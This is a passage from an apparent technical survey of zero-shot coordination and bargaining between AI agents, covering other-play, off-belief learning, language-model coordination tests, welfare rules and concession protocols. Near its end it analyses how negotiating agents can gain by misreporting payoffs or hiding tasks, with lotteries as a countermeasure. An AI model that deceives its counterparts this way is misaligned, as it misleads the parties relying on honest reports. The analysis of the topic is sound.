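The lamp allows two equally good codes, since "on" can mean cat or dog. Alice and Bob earn 10 if they use the same code and −10 if they don't. Removing the wall earns them 10 − 5 = 5 without any code. If their codes match with probability q, signalling earns on average 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. Strangers with no reason to prefer either code match half the time, so signalling earns them 0 on average.

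Suppose a developer trains four pairs by self-play, and "on" comes to mean cat in runs 1 and 3 and dog in runs 2 and 4. This gives the following cross-play table.

| | Bob from run 1 | Bob from run 2 | Bob from run 3 | Bob from run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice from run 1** | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice from run 2** | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| **Alice from run 3** | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice from run 4** | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |

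Every run gets a perfect self-play score, shown on the diagonal, but the other twelve cells average −3.3. The developer can also see from the pattern that there are two codes and which runs share each one. Hu and colleagues found this chequered pattern when they trained ten pairs by self-play. About half the pairings earned 10 and the rest −10.

### Other-play

Other-play, the method that the 2020 paper proposed, stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices that a stranger might make differently. It starts from the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

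E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with equal probability for each, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed to match. In practice, training goes like this:

1. Before each game, the training program draws a relabelling for each agent separately. In Hanabi it shuffles the five colours, which it can do in 120 ways.
2. Each agent sees the game and acts under its own labels, so a card that one agent sees as blue may look red to the other.
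3. The agents play and learn from the score as usual.

A code in which "blue" means "play your first card" no longer pays, because the partner sees a different colour from game to game.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten levers. Two players each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but a stranger cannot tell which. Under other-play, each of the nine has an expected score of 1/9, or about 0.11, because relabelling can turn it into any of the others. Relabelling leaves the tenth lever unchanged, so its expected score is 0.9. Agents trained by other-play choose it and match every time. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, other-play would do no better than a random choice.

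In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score of SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Without other-play, training the agents to also predict whether each of their cards is playable or can be discarded raised the score to 17.65. Using both methods raised it to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, including points scored in games where they lost all their lives. That happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck and tied in two.

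### What other-play leaves open

The 2020 paper argued that other-play is the best method designers could agree on, and that none of them would gain by switching to another. The proof assumed that only one policy gets the highest other-play score. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that several policies can share the highest score, and that these policies can be incompatible with each other.

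Suppose two agents choose between two equally good formats twice in a row, and they happen to match in the first round. They will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Neither rule depends on what the formats are called, so both rules get the same other-play score when the formats are relabelled. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they won't match in the second round.

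In Hanabi, one agent trained by other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't break this code, because it treats them all alike, but it is still a private code that a stranger would not know. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this flaw may explain the gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play scores in the basic version of other-play, in which case more thorough training would not close the gap.

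Treutlein and colleagues address this with a tie-breaking rule that ranks equally good policies the same way for every designer. In the two-round example, the rule "prefer the policy that changes its action less often" would select repeating. They prove that other-play with such a rule is optimal for the problem as they formalise it. But they find this result unsatisfying because the designers would have to agree on an arbitrary ranking beforehand, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They propose a stricter version of the problem in which designers may share high-level ideas about training but no code, parameters or random seeds. They leave its exact definition to later work.

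### Off-belief learning

A private code needs two things that reinforce each other: a habit of sending the signal and a habit of interpreting it. Off-belief learning prevents this by fixing in advance how agents interpret past actions. It starts with a simple policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁. At every step, π₁ takes the best action on the assumption that everyone followed π₀ until now and that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. In Cat and Dog this works as follows:

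1. Suppose Bob sees the lamp on. If Alice acted at random, the lamp gives no information about the animal. A guess is worth 0 on average and bailing out is worth 0.5, so he bails out.
2. Suppose Alice has removed the wall. Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, for 10.
3. Alice can work out what Bob will do. Using the lamp is worth 0.5, bailing out is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 5, so she removes the wall.

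All the off-belief agents in the ten-run experiment did this and earned 5 with every partner. Agents that reasoned in levels did worse. Those that expected a random partner bailed out, because such a partner would make poor use of whatever it saw, and those at higher levels went straight to incompatible codes.

Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning has exactly one result for a given starting policy π₀ and a fixed setting for how strongly agents favour better actions. Agents that separate developers build from the same π₀ should therefore be compatible. In Hanabi, agents trained this way from random play scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so agents can score nearly 21 points without private codes.

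Developers can repeat the procedure starting from π₁. An agent at the second level expects its partner to have played sensibly, so if the partner passes up an action that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to take it. After four levels, the scores were 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. Further levels bring back some conventions, but each follows from the level below rather than from chance in training. The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory because small training errors grow from level to level, and in Cat and Dog the higher-level runs began to diverge.

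The method also requires players to take turns. When they act at the same moment, nobody has past actions to interpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. Developers can avoid this by treating one player as moving first and hiding that move from the other. The result is unique but may be poor. In the game with ten levers, the second player would assume that the first had chosen at random. Each lever with a reward of 1 would then have an expected reward of 0.1, and the last lever only 0.09. Both players would therefore choose at random among the other nine and match one time in nine, while other-play agents match every time.

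### K-level training and varied partners

Level-k reasoning can also be used to train agents, with each level learning to respond to the one below, starting from random play. "Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination reports an attempt at this in Hanabi that was abandoned because the fifth level averaged only 2.04 in cross-play.

Cui, Hu and colleagues got much better results in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). When they trained five levels one at a time, for 24 hours each, the fifth level scored 17.17 in cross-play. When they trained all five at once, for 24 hours in total, it scored 22.14.

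This happens because an agent can learn too much about a partner that never changes. In the one-at-a-time version, a fifth-level agent scored 22.77 with the fourth-level agent it had trained with but only 17.04 with fourth-level agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with its training partner and in about 20% of games with the others. In the simultaneous version, each agent's partner is still learning, so the agent meets a wider range of behaviour, including the nearly random play of early training. It can't rely on any detailed code, because the partner may soon drop it. In this version, the fifth-level agent scored 23.47 with its training partner and 23.16 with fourth-level agents from other runs.

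Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent against all the levels, with most weight on the top two. This agent scored 23.29 in cross-play. Training with varied partners can help, but it matters who the partners are. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the lever game, many self-play agents would be spread over the nine levers with a reward of 1. An agent trained against them would learn to choose among those nine at random, and would never discover that careful designers can coordinate on the tenth.

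### Hanabi scores, then and now

The table gives average scores from 2020 to 2022. Clone Bot is an agent that Cui and colleagues trained to imitate people, using about 209,000 games from an online platform.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot | What it needs besides the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 | Nothing |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | A list of symmetries |
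| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | A simulator of the game |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | A simulator of the game |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 | Nothing |
| K-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 | Nothing |
| The same, with a reply to all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 | Nothing |

The SAD agents used a different network from the rest, so their row is not strictly comparable. Cui and colleagues claimed the best score with Clone Bot, but they listed off-belief learning at 16.00, while the off-belief learning paper reports 16.76. Their method and off-belief learning are too close to rank on this evidence.

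These scores are now out of date. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best zero-shot methods now score above 24, citing 2025 work by Johannes Forkel and colleagues. It also gives scores of above 20 for experienced human players and around 15 for the strongest large language model agents. The score for the language model agents is inflated, because software made deductions for them and they kept their points after losing all their lives.

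### Nine small games for language models

The methods above rely on many practice games. Language-model agents usually start from a written description of the task, so developers cannot apply those methods to them directly. Hayler and colleagues tested such agents in small games because a failure in Hanabi could come from bad planning as easily as from bad coordination.

They tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the situation and chooses one action at a time. A code agent writes a program in advance that can play either role. Both kinds had instructions to aim for high scores with independently developed partners. The table shows how often text agents failed badly when a model played with a copy of itself. The second figure in each pair is for agents that also received a set of written principles, described below.

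| Game | What the agents must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal once, or pay to reveal the answer | 53%, 0% | 9%, 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Do the same over ten rounds, with time to build a code | 4%, 0% | 16%, 0% |
| The same, permuted signals | Build a code without knowing which signal each button sends | 8%, 4% | 14%, 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when one code is best | 23%, 5% | 10%, 18% |
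| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card when two codes are equally good | 21%, 3% | 20%, 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it too long | 14%, 30% | 10%, 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a gap that fits only one | 0%, 0% | 2%, 2% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and column that meet at a paying cell | 34%, 3% | 22%, 16% |
| Permuted Levers | Match on one of five levers, numbered differently for each agent | 2%, 2% | 2%, 2% |

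Hayler and colleagues modelled the tunnel game on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept trying to let the other pass. It is one of only two games in which both models rarely failed. The other is Permuted Levers, where a failure means not matching even once in ten rounds, so the low failure rate is less impressive than it looks. The agents averaged 6.1 and 7.2 matches in ten rounds, while the coin-tossing procedure that Crawford and Haller's work suggests would average 8.4.

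The gap between self-play and cross-play is clearer in code agents. The averages below are for programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Game | A program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
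| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

In Cat and Dog, programs by different models did about as well as if they had chosen their codes by tossing a coin. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always scored 10 with each other but averaged −1.63 with programs by other models. A developer who tested only Gemini agents would have concluded that they coordinate perfectly.

The written reasoning of text agents shows how this happens. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that revealing the animal was safe and that any code would be arbitrary, but still chose to turn the lamp on for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that a light naturally meant dog because it is a kind of warning. Grok 4.1 Fast and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking made a cruder mistake. They turned the lamp on no matter which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information.

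### When wording helps and when it misleads

Renaming the options in Cat and Dog changed how most of the models played, even though it leaves the payoffs unchanged and so shouldn't affect an agent that knows it has no shared code. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", OpenAI's GPT models revealed the animal more often, while the small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think revealed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B bail out more often.

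Many code agents tried to base a code on the order of the words. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", which pairs "on" with cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "off" with cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Labels can help programs coordinate very well when they suggest only one order. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the programs mostly paired action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. Programs written by different models therefore scored 9.53 together, more than the 8 that methods ignoring labels would get by playing without a code. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs favour the opposite pairing. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order, and the score between models fell to 6.48.

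Hayler and colleagues built another game to isolate this conflict. One lever pays slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow marks a different one. Either lever could serve as a focal point. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever marked by the arrow in all six of its runs.

Text agents were better than code agents at using meaning in a game where one player must hint at a card by showing a different card. They did about as well as people, even when the right hint had no visible features in common with the target. Code agents did badly because they fell back on sorting the cards.

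The models did worse when they knew that their partner was an identical copy, even though a copy should find the same code natural. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time under the normal instructions and about 5% of the time when it knew that its partner was a copy. In the second case, it switched on the lamp whichever animal it saw. The models acted as if they had a natural code to share with their copies, but they had no consistent one.

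### More capable models and more reasoning

Two of the smaller models in the study, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best policy for playing Cat and Dog with strangers. In the role of Alice they revealed the animal, and in the role of Bob they bailed out when they saw only a lamp. Larger models that were better at mathematics and programming did not find this policy.

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at the low reasoning setting to 0.86 at the high one, because longer reasoning more often led to the conclusion that a shared code existed. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores varied too little to distinguish from chance. Newer models improved with more reasoning, though by very different amounts. The table shows how often each revealed the animal when playing Alice.

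| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so developers can't assume that upgrading a model will improve coordination. They should repeat the tests after every upgrade.

### Shared written principles

Designers of trained agents can agree on a learning method. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose that independent developers all add the same short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, to their agents' instructions. Their first version tells an agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent should ask whether an equivalent code could replace the one it has in mind, and whether two similar players could swap roles.

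Hayler and colleagues tested the principles in Cat and Dog by pairing four models with each other and with themselves, making 16 combinations, and playing five games with each. With the principles, every game earned 5. Without them, the averages ranged from −1 to 7, and showing the models examples of good coordination in other games did not make them reliable. Alice's developer benefits from adopting the principles even if Bob's ignores them, because any sensible Bob guesses correctly once he can see the animal. If only Bob follows them and Alice uses the lamp, he bails out and the pair gets 0.5.

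The principles reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent and in five for GPT-5.2, but they also made the agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the agents see the reward after each round, so they can test whether they read a signal the same way and use what they learn in later rounds. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 without the principles and exactly 50 with them, because it gave up part of the reward to reveal the answer in every round. Its failure rate fell only from 4% to 0%. On the bridge, each agent waited for the other to go first, and Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%.

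Code agents gained less. With the principles, programs written by different models averaged 4.46 in Cat and Dog, up from −0.51. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, their average dropped from 9.53 to 7.10 because some programs no longer used the alphabetical code that had been working.

Hayler and colleagues also had a language model propose and revise principles, keeping those that improved cross-play in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The resulting set, about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one, tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It worked better than the handwritten set for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, but neither set raised text agents' scores in a reduced form of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers.

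Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to too much confidence, because a mistaken code can be catastrophic. That is a fair judgement for agents that meet once, but agents that will meet many times and can tolerate a few early failures may lose nearly half of their possible reward by following the same principles. Off-belief learning has a similar weakness, since an agent that treats its partner's past actions as random can't learn a code from them.

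### A testing procedure

A developer can combine these experiments into a test for a new agent:

1. Build several versions of the agent independently, varying the random seed, the network or model, and the wording of the instructions. Score each in self-play.
2. Pair every version with every other, in both roles, and put the scores in a table.
3. Repeat some pairings after changing the names, order or language of the options for one agent only.
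4. Pair the agent with agents by other developers, including some that follow a different convention on purpose, and with people if it will meet them.
5. Count serious failures separately from the average score, and compare both with what the agents could get from a safe option.

A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores, such as the 21 points for SAD agents, means that the agents rely on private codes. If both scores are low, the agents may just play badly. K-level agents trained one level at a time scored about 17 points in both, so they had no gap, but they were far from the best players.

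A small gap shows only that the versions in the test are compatible with each other. The self-play agent that scored 9.15 with people had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Other-play agents averaged 21.77 in cross-play because nearly all of them used number hints to mark playable cards. The same agents averaged 4.05 when Hu and colleagues paired them with an agent that used colour hints instead. The fourth step is meant to catch such cases.

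An average score can also hide failures. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, a pair that earns 10 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest has the same average as a pair that always takes the safe 8. Rare failures take many games to find. A pair with no failures in five games could still have a true failure rate as high as 45% (at the 95% confidence level), and after 100 games without a failure the rate could still be as high as 3%.

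Hayler and colleagues describe success in their small games as necessary but not sufficient for coordination in the real world. An agent that passes may still fail with a partner whose convention was missing from the test, or in a longer task that also requires planning. Because both agents receive the same score in all these games, the games don't test whether agents can coordinate when they prefer different conventions or have different ideas of fairness.

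## Agreeing on a convention when values differ

Two companies that prefer different formats could agree beforehand on a rule for dividing the gains and build agents that follow it. But several reasonable rules exist, and they lead to different formats.

### Four rules for dividing the gains

Stastny and colleagues list four welfare functions that economists often discuss. A welfare function is a rule for scoring outcomes for all the agents together. Three of the four depend on the disagreement payoffs, which the agents get if they fail to agree. In the two-format game, both payoffs are 0.

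- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the payoffs.
- The egalitarian rule makes the smallest gain over the disagreement payoffs as large as possible.
- The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same share of the largest gain it could hope for.

Suppose the agents can see a shared random signal and use it to choose A together with probability p and B together otherwise. The first company then expects 2 + 2p and the second expects 2 − p. The sum is 4 + p, so the utilitarian rule selects A every time. The smaller payoff is 2 − p, so the egalitarian rule selects B every time. The product is 4 + 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 1/2. The companies' highest possible payoffs are 4 and 2, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first company twice as much as the second, which also happens when p is 1/2.

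| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product | Share of best possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 100%, 50% |
| Both use B | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 50%, 100% |
| Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 75%, 75% |

Without the coin, the Nash rule produces a tie, because A and B both have a payoff product of 4. If the disagreement payoffs are the 4/3 and 2/3 that the companies can guarantee themselves, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select the fair coin, but the egalitarian rule now selects a coin with a 2/9 chance of landing on A.

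The rules select the same outcome in some games. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for one match and (2, 3) for the other, a fair coin would give each company 2.5 on average, and no rule that treats the companies alike would rank anything higher. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the second equilibrium, but no impartial rule could rank it above the first, because swapping the players' payoffs in the first gives (10, 15), which is better than (1, 11) for both players.

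### The axioms that divide the rules

All four rules select Pareto-optimal outcomes and are impartial, meaning that swapping the agents' payoffs doesn't change an outcome's score. They differ in three other properties.

| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The units of each agent's payoff don't matter | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
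| Raising a payoff never leaves any agent worse off | No | Yes | No | Only in a weaker form |

Suppose the second company measures its payoffs in units a quarter of the size, so that it gets 4 from A and 8 from B. The sum is now 8 for A and 10 for B, so the utilitarian rule switches to B. The smaller payoff is now 4 for A and 2 for B, so the egalitarian rule switches to A. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select the fair coin, since only the units have changed. Companies that want to use the sum or the minimum therefore need an accepted way to compare their gains, which is easier for money than for most other things.

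The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's choice depends on options that it doesn't select. If the companies forbid any coin that lands on A more than half the time, the fair coin is still available and the Nash rule still selects it. But the most the first company can get falls from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule switches to a coin that lands on A two times in seven.

If the second company improves its software so that its payoff from B rises from 2 to 3.5, the first company's payoff falls from 4 to 2 under the utilitarian rule and from 3 to 2.4 under the Nash rule. The first company then has a reason to obstruct the improvement. Under the egalitarian rule, its payoff rises from 2 to about 2.7. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, it falls from 3 to about 2.8, although Stastny and colleagues credit that rule with protecting every agent from such losses. The rule guarantees only that the payoff of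 the company whose prospects have improved doesn't fall.

John Nash proved in 1950 that, if the agents can use lotteries, his rule is the only Pareto-optimal and impartial rule with the first two properties in the table. A company that rejects the Nash rule must therefore reject at least one of these four properties. The companies can then argue about specific properties instead of which outcome feels fair, but the proof doesn't determine which property they should give up.

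### The coin as a correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent its own part. Each agent does best by following the recommendation if the others follow theirs. Let P(X, Y) be the probability that the device recommends X to the first agent and Y to the second. In the two-format game, the agents will follow it if

- 4P(A, A) ≥ 2P(A, B), so the first agent uses A when told to;
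- 2P(B, B) ≥ 4P(B, A), so the first agent uses B when told to;
- P(A, A) ≥ 2P(B, A), so the second agent uses A when told to;
- 2P(B, B) ≥ P(A, B), so the second agent uses B when told to.

A shared coin never recommends a mismatch, so P(A, B) and P(B, A) are 0 and all four conditions hold.

The conditions also hold for a coin that lands on A 90% or 10% of the time. The equilibrium only explains why the agents obey the coin once they have it, so the companies need a fairness rule to choose its bias. They also have to trust the source of the random signal and agree in advance on which toss counts, because the loser would want another. If they meet many times, they can avoid these difficulties by alternating between A and B, which gives the same average payoffs.

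### What happened when agents learned different rules

Normative disagreement occurs when agents follow different reasonable rules for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Stastny and colleagues studied it in 2021 by having neural networks play four games. The networks were tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about modern agents, but the games show how the failure arises.

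| Game | What the players do | Does cheating pay? | Are there rival fair outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect each round | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Collect coins on a grid for 1 each; a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour | Yes | No |
| Repeated two-format game | Choose A or B each round | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Collect joint coins, which both must reach together and which favour one player, or solo coins of their own colour | Yes | Yes |

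In the asymmetric Coin Game, the players maximise the sum of their rewards by always taking the joint coins. A rule that also promotes equality lets the player who gains less from joint coins occasionally take a solo coin.

The researchers trained agents with two learning algorithms. Under Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent considers how its changes will affect what its partner learns next. LOLA has no explicit fairness rule. The other algorithm, a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts from a welfare function that the designer chooses. It trains one policy to maximise this function and another to punish the partner, and it switches to the second when the partner seems to be cheating. Some of these agents used the utilitarian rule, and the rest used an inequality-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty from the sum of the players' rewards when one player's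 recent rewards exceed the other's.

Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing by whichever welfare function gave it the highest score, to avoid favouring one idea of fairness. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the agents did as well as possible under at least one of the functions. For example, if the two functions were the sum and the minimum, always using A and always using B would both score 1, the fair coin would score 0.9 and always mismatching would score 0.

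In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated, since each game has one obvious way to cooperate. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same welfare function and fell sharply when they followed different ones. LOLA agents in the repeated two-format game always did well with their training partners, but different runs settled on different formats.

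The tit-for-tat agents failed in both games. In the two-format game, they didn't treat a mismatch as cheating, so they had no way to respond to it and kept repeating it. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they sometimes punished their partner for following its fairness rule because they took this to be cheating.

Some details weaken the evidence. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs of the two-format game when agents trained on the sum learned the egalitarian outcome instead. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian. They saw little extra failure between the two groups, as expected, since the groups hardly differed.

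### Agents that accept several rules

Stastny and colleagues then built what they call norm-adaptive agents, which can change rules. Each agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and begins with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different function in the set, the agent draws again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of these functions.

The table shows average scores in the asymmetric Coin Game. The rows list the rules one player accepts, and the columns list the rules the other accepts.

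| | Utilitarian only | Inequality-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 rises to 0.69 if the inequality-averse player also accepts the utilitarian rule, and to 0.91 if the utilitarian player also accepts the inequality-averse one. If the two players instead swap rules, they can score 0.92 despite still having no rule in common. This is probably because one player gains more from the joint coins than the other. They clash when the player who gains less wants compensation that the other won't allow, but not when the player who gains more is willing to give compensation that the other never asks for. In the repeated two-format game, agents failed only when their sets had no rule in common.

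Drawing again at random works well with two rules but gets slower as the number of rules grows, just as choosing formats at random does. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents with many rules should favour the rules their partner is more likely to follow.

### Why flexibility invites exploitation

An agent that accepts both formats ends up using B with a partner that accepts only B. If we ignore the few rounds lost to mismatches, the companies therefore face the following game when they decide how flexible to make their agents.

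| | Second agent accepts both | Second agent insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the second company builds a flexible agent, the first does better by building one that insists on A, and the reverse is also true. In each of the game's two pure equilibria, one company insists and the other gives way. The companies therefore have to coordinate on who will be flexible, which is the original bargaining problem in another form.

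Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Suppose the first agent's strategy comes from an equilibrium in which both use A, and the second's comes from one in which both use B. The first agent can't average more than 2 against this partner, because 2 is its payoff in the B equilibrium and no change of strategy can improve on that. For the same reason, the second agent can't average more than 1, its payoff in the A equilibrium. An agent that does better than this against partners with other rules must give up being in equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it. Agents can also do much worse than (2, 1), because two agents that punish each other for following different rules may never stop punishing.

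The experiments assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards and that a designer had listed the acceptable rules. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead discuss the axioms and choose a rule together. Such agents would need a procedure for negotiating.

### Negotiating by concessions

In work published in 1994, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin asked what rules companies should set for negotiations between their programs. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes their best-known procedure, in which two agents choose from a finite list of deals.

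1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal, they adopt it. If this is true of both proposals, they toss a coin.
3. Otherwise, each agent either concedes, by proposing a deal that is better for its partner, or repeats its last proposal.
4. If both repeat, the negotiation fails and both get 0.

The negotiation always ends, because each agent can make only a finite number of concessions. To decide who should concede, Rosenschein and Zlotkin used an older idea from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Let xᵢ be agent i's current proposal, xⱼ its partner's, and uᵢ agent i's payoff. The agent's willingness to risk failure is

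Zᵢ = (uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(xⱼ)) / uᵢ(xᵢ),

the share of its own proposal's value that it would lose by accepting its partner's. The agent with the lower figure concedes. If the figures are equal, both do.

Suppose the first agent proposes A, for (4, 1), and the second proposes a coin that lands on A 20% of the time, for (2.4, 1.8). The first agent would lose 1.6/4 = 40% by accepting the other's proposal and the second would lose 0.8/1.8 = 44%, so the first concedes. John Harsanyi justified this rule by considering the risk of refusal. If the first agent thinks its partner will refuse A with probability r, holding out is worth 4(1 − r), which is less than 2.4 if r is above 40%. So Z is the highest risk of refusal at which holding out is still worthwhile.

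Rearranging the formula shows that the agent whose proposal has the lower product of payoffs always concedes. Here the products are 4 and 4.32. Agents that follow the rule therefore reach the deal that the Nash rule selects. If the agents start from A and B and can choose among coins with biases in steps of 10 percentage points, they are equally willing to risk failure at every stage. Each concedes five times, and they agree on the fair coin.

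The last step can go wrong. If A and B are the only deals available, both agents are equally willing to risk failure at the start, so both should concede. They then toss a coin between the two formats, which gives them expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. But the first agent gets 4 if it holds out while the second concedes. If neither concedes, both get 0. These are the same payoffs as in the table on flexible agents. Endriss notes that the agents can restore equilibrium by randomising whether they concede at this point, but they will then sometimes fail to agree. In this example, each holds out with probability 1/3, so they fail one time in nine, and their expected payoffs fall to 2.67 and 1.33.

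A simpler procedure avoids this. Each agent proposes one deal, and the agents adopt the one with the higher product of payoffs, or toss a coin if the products are equal. Each agent does best to propose its favourite among the deals with the highest product. In the two-format game, the first agent proposes A, the second proposes B, and they toss a coin, so no payoff is wasted. But the companies have to accept the Nash rule beforehand, and a company that prefers the egalitarian rule has no reason to.

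With more than two agents, "concession" becomes ambiguous, and Endriss compares seven definitions. If a new proposal counts as a concession when it is better for at least one other agent, the negotiation may never end, because an agent can alternate between two proposals that each please a different partner. The other six definitions guarantee that the negotiation ends.

### The incentive to lie

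These procedures use the agents' payoffs, and an agent may gain by misreporting them. If the second company claims that A is worth nothing to it, the product becomes (2 + 2p)(2 − 2p), which is highest when p is 0. The agents then always use B, and the second company gets 2 instead of 1.5. If the first company also lies, by claiming that B is worth nothing to it, the agents return to the fair coin. In other games, such exaggerations can make it seem that no deal would benefit both sides.

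Rosenschein and Zlotkin also studied agents that lie about their tasks. In one of their examples, two postmen start from a post office on a circular road that is 8 units long. The first has letters for two addresses and the second has a letter for one. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 units. If they are honest, they toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, and each walks 4 units on average.

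Now suppose the first postman hides a letter for an address 1 unit away. Delivering only his other letter would take him 6 units, so he can't reasonably accept a deal that makes him walk all the way round. The second postman therefore has to take both declared letters, and the first walks 2 units to deliver the hidden one, instead of an expected 4.

A lottery removes the advantage of hiding a letter. The postmen toss a weighted coin to decide who delivers all the declared letters. Under the Nash rule, the liar has a 3/8 chance of walking 8 units. Otherwise he walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. His average is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units, slightly more than he would walk if he were honest.

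This solution doesn't work for every lie, because an agent can invent a task that it could make real if necessary, such as a letter that it writes on the spot. But Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that under such lotteries no agent gains by lying about its tasks if any extra task adds no more to a large workload than to a small one. Sending faxes, where the only cost is connecting to each destination, meets this condition, but delivering letters on a general road network doesn't. Designers should therefore check what kind of task their agents will share before relying on honest reports.

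### How language models bargain

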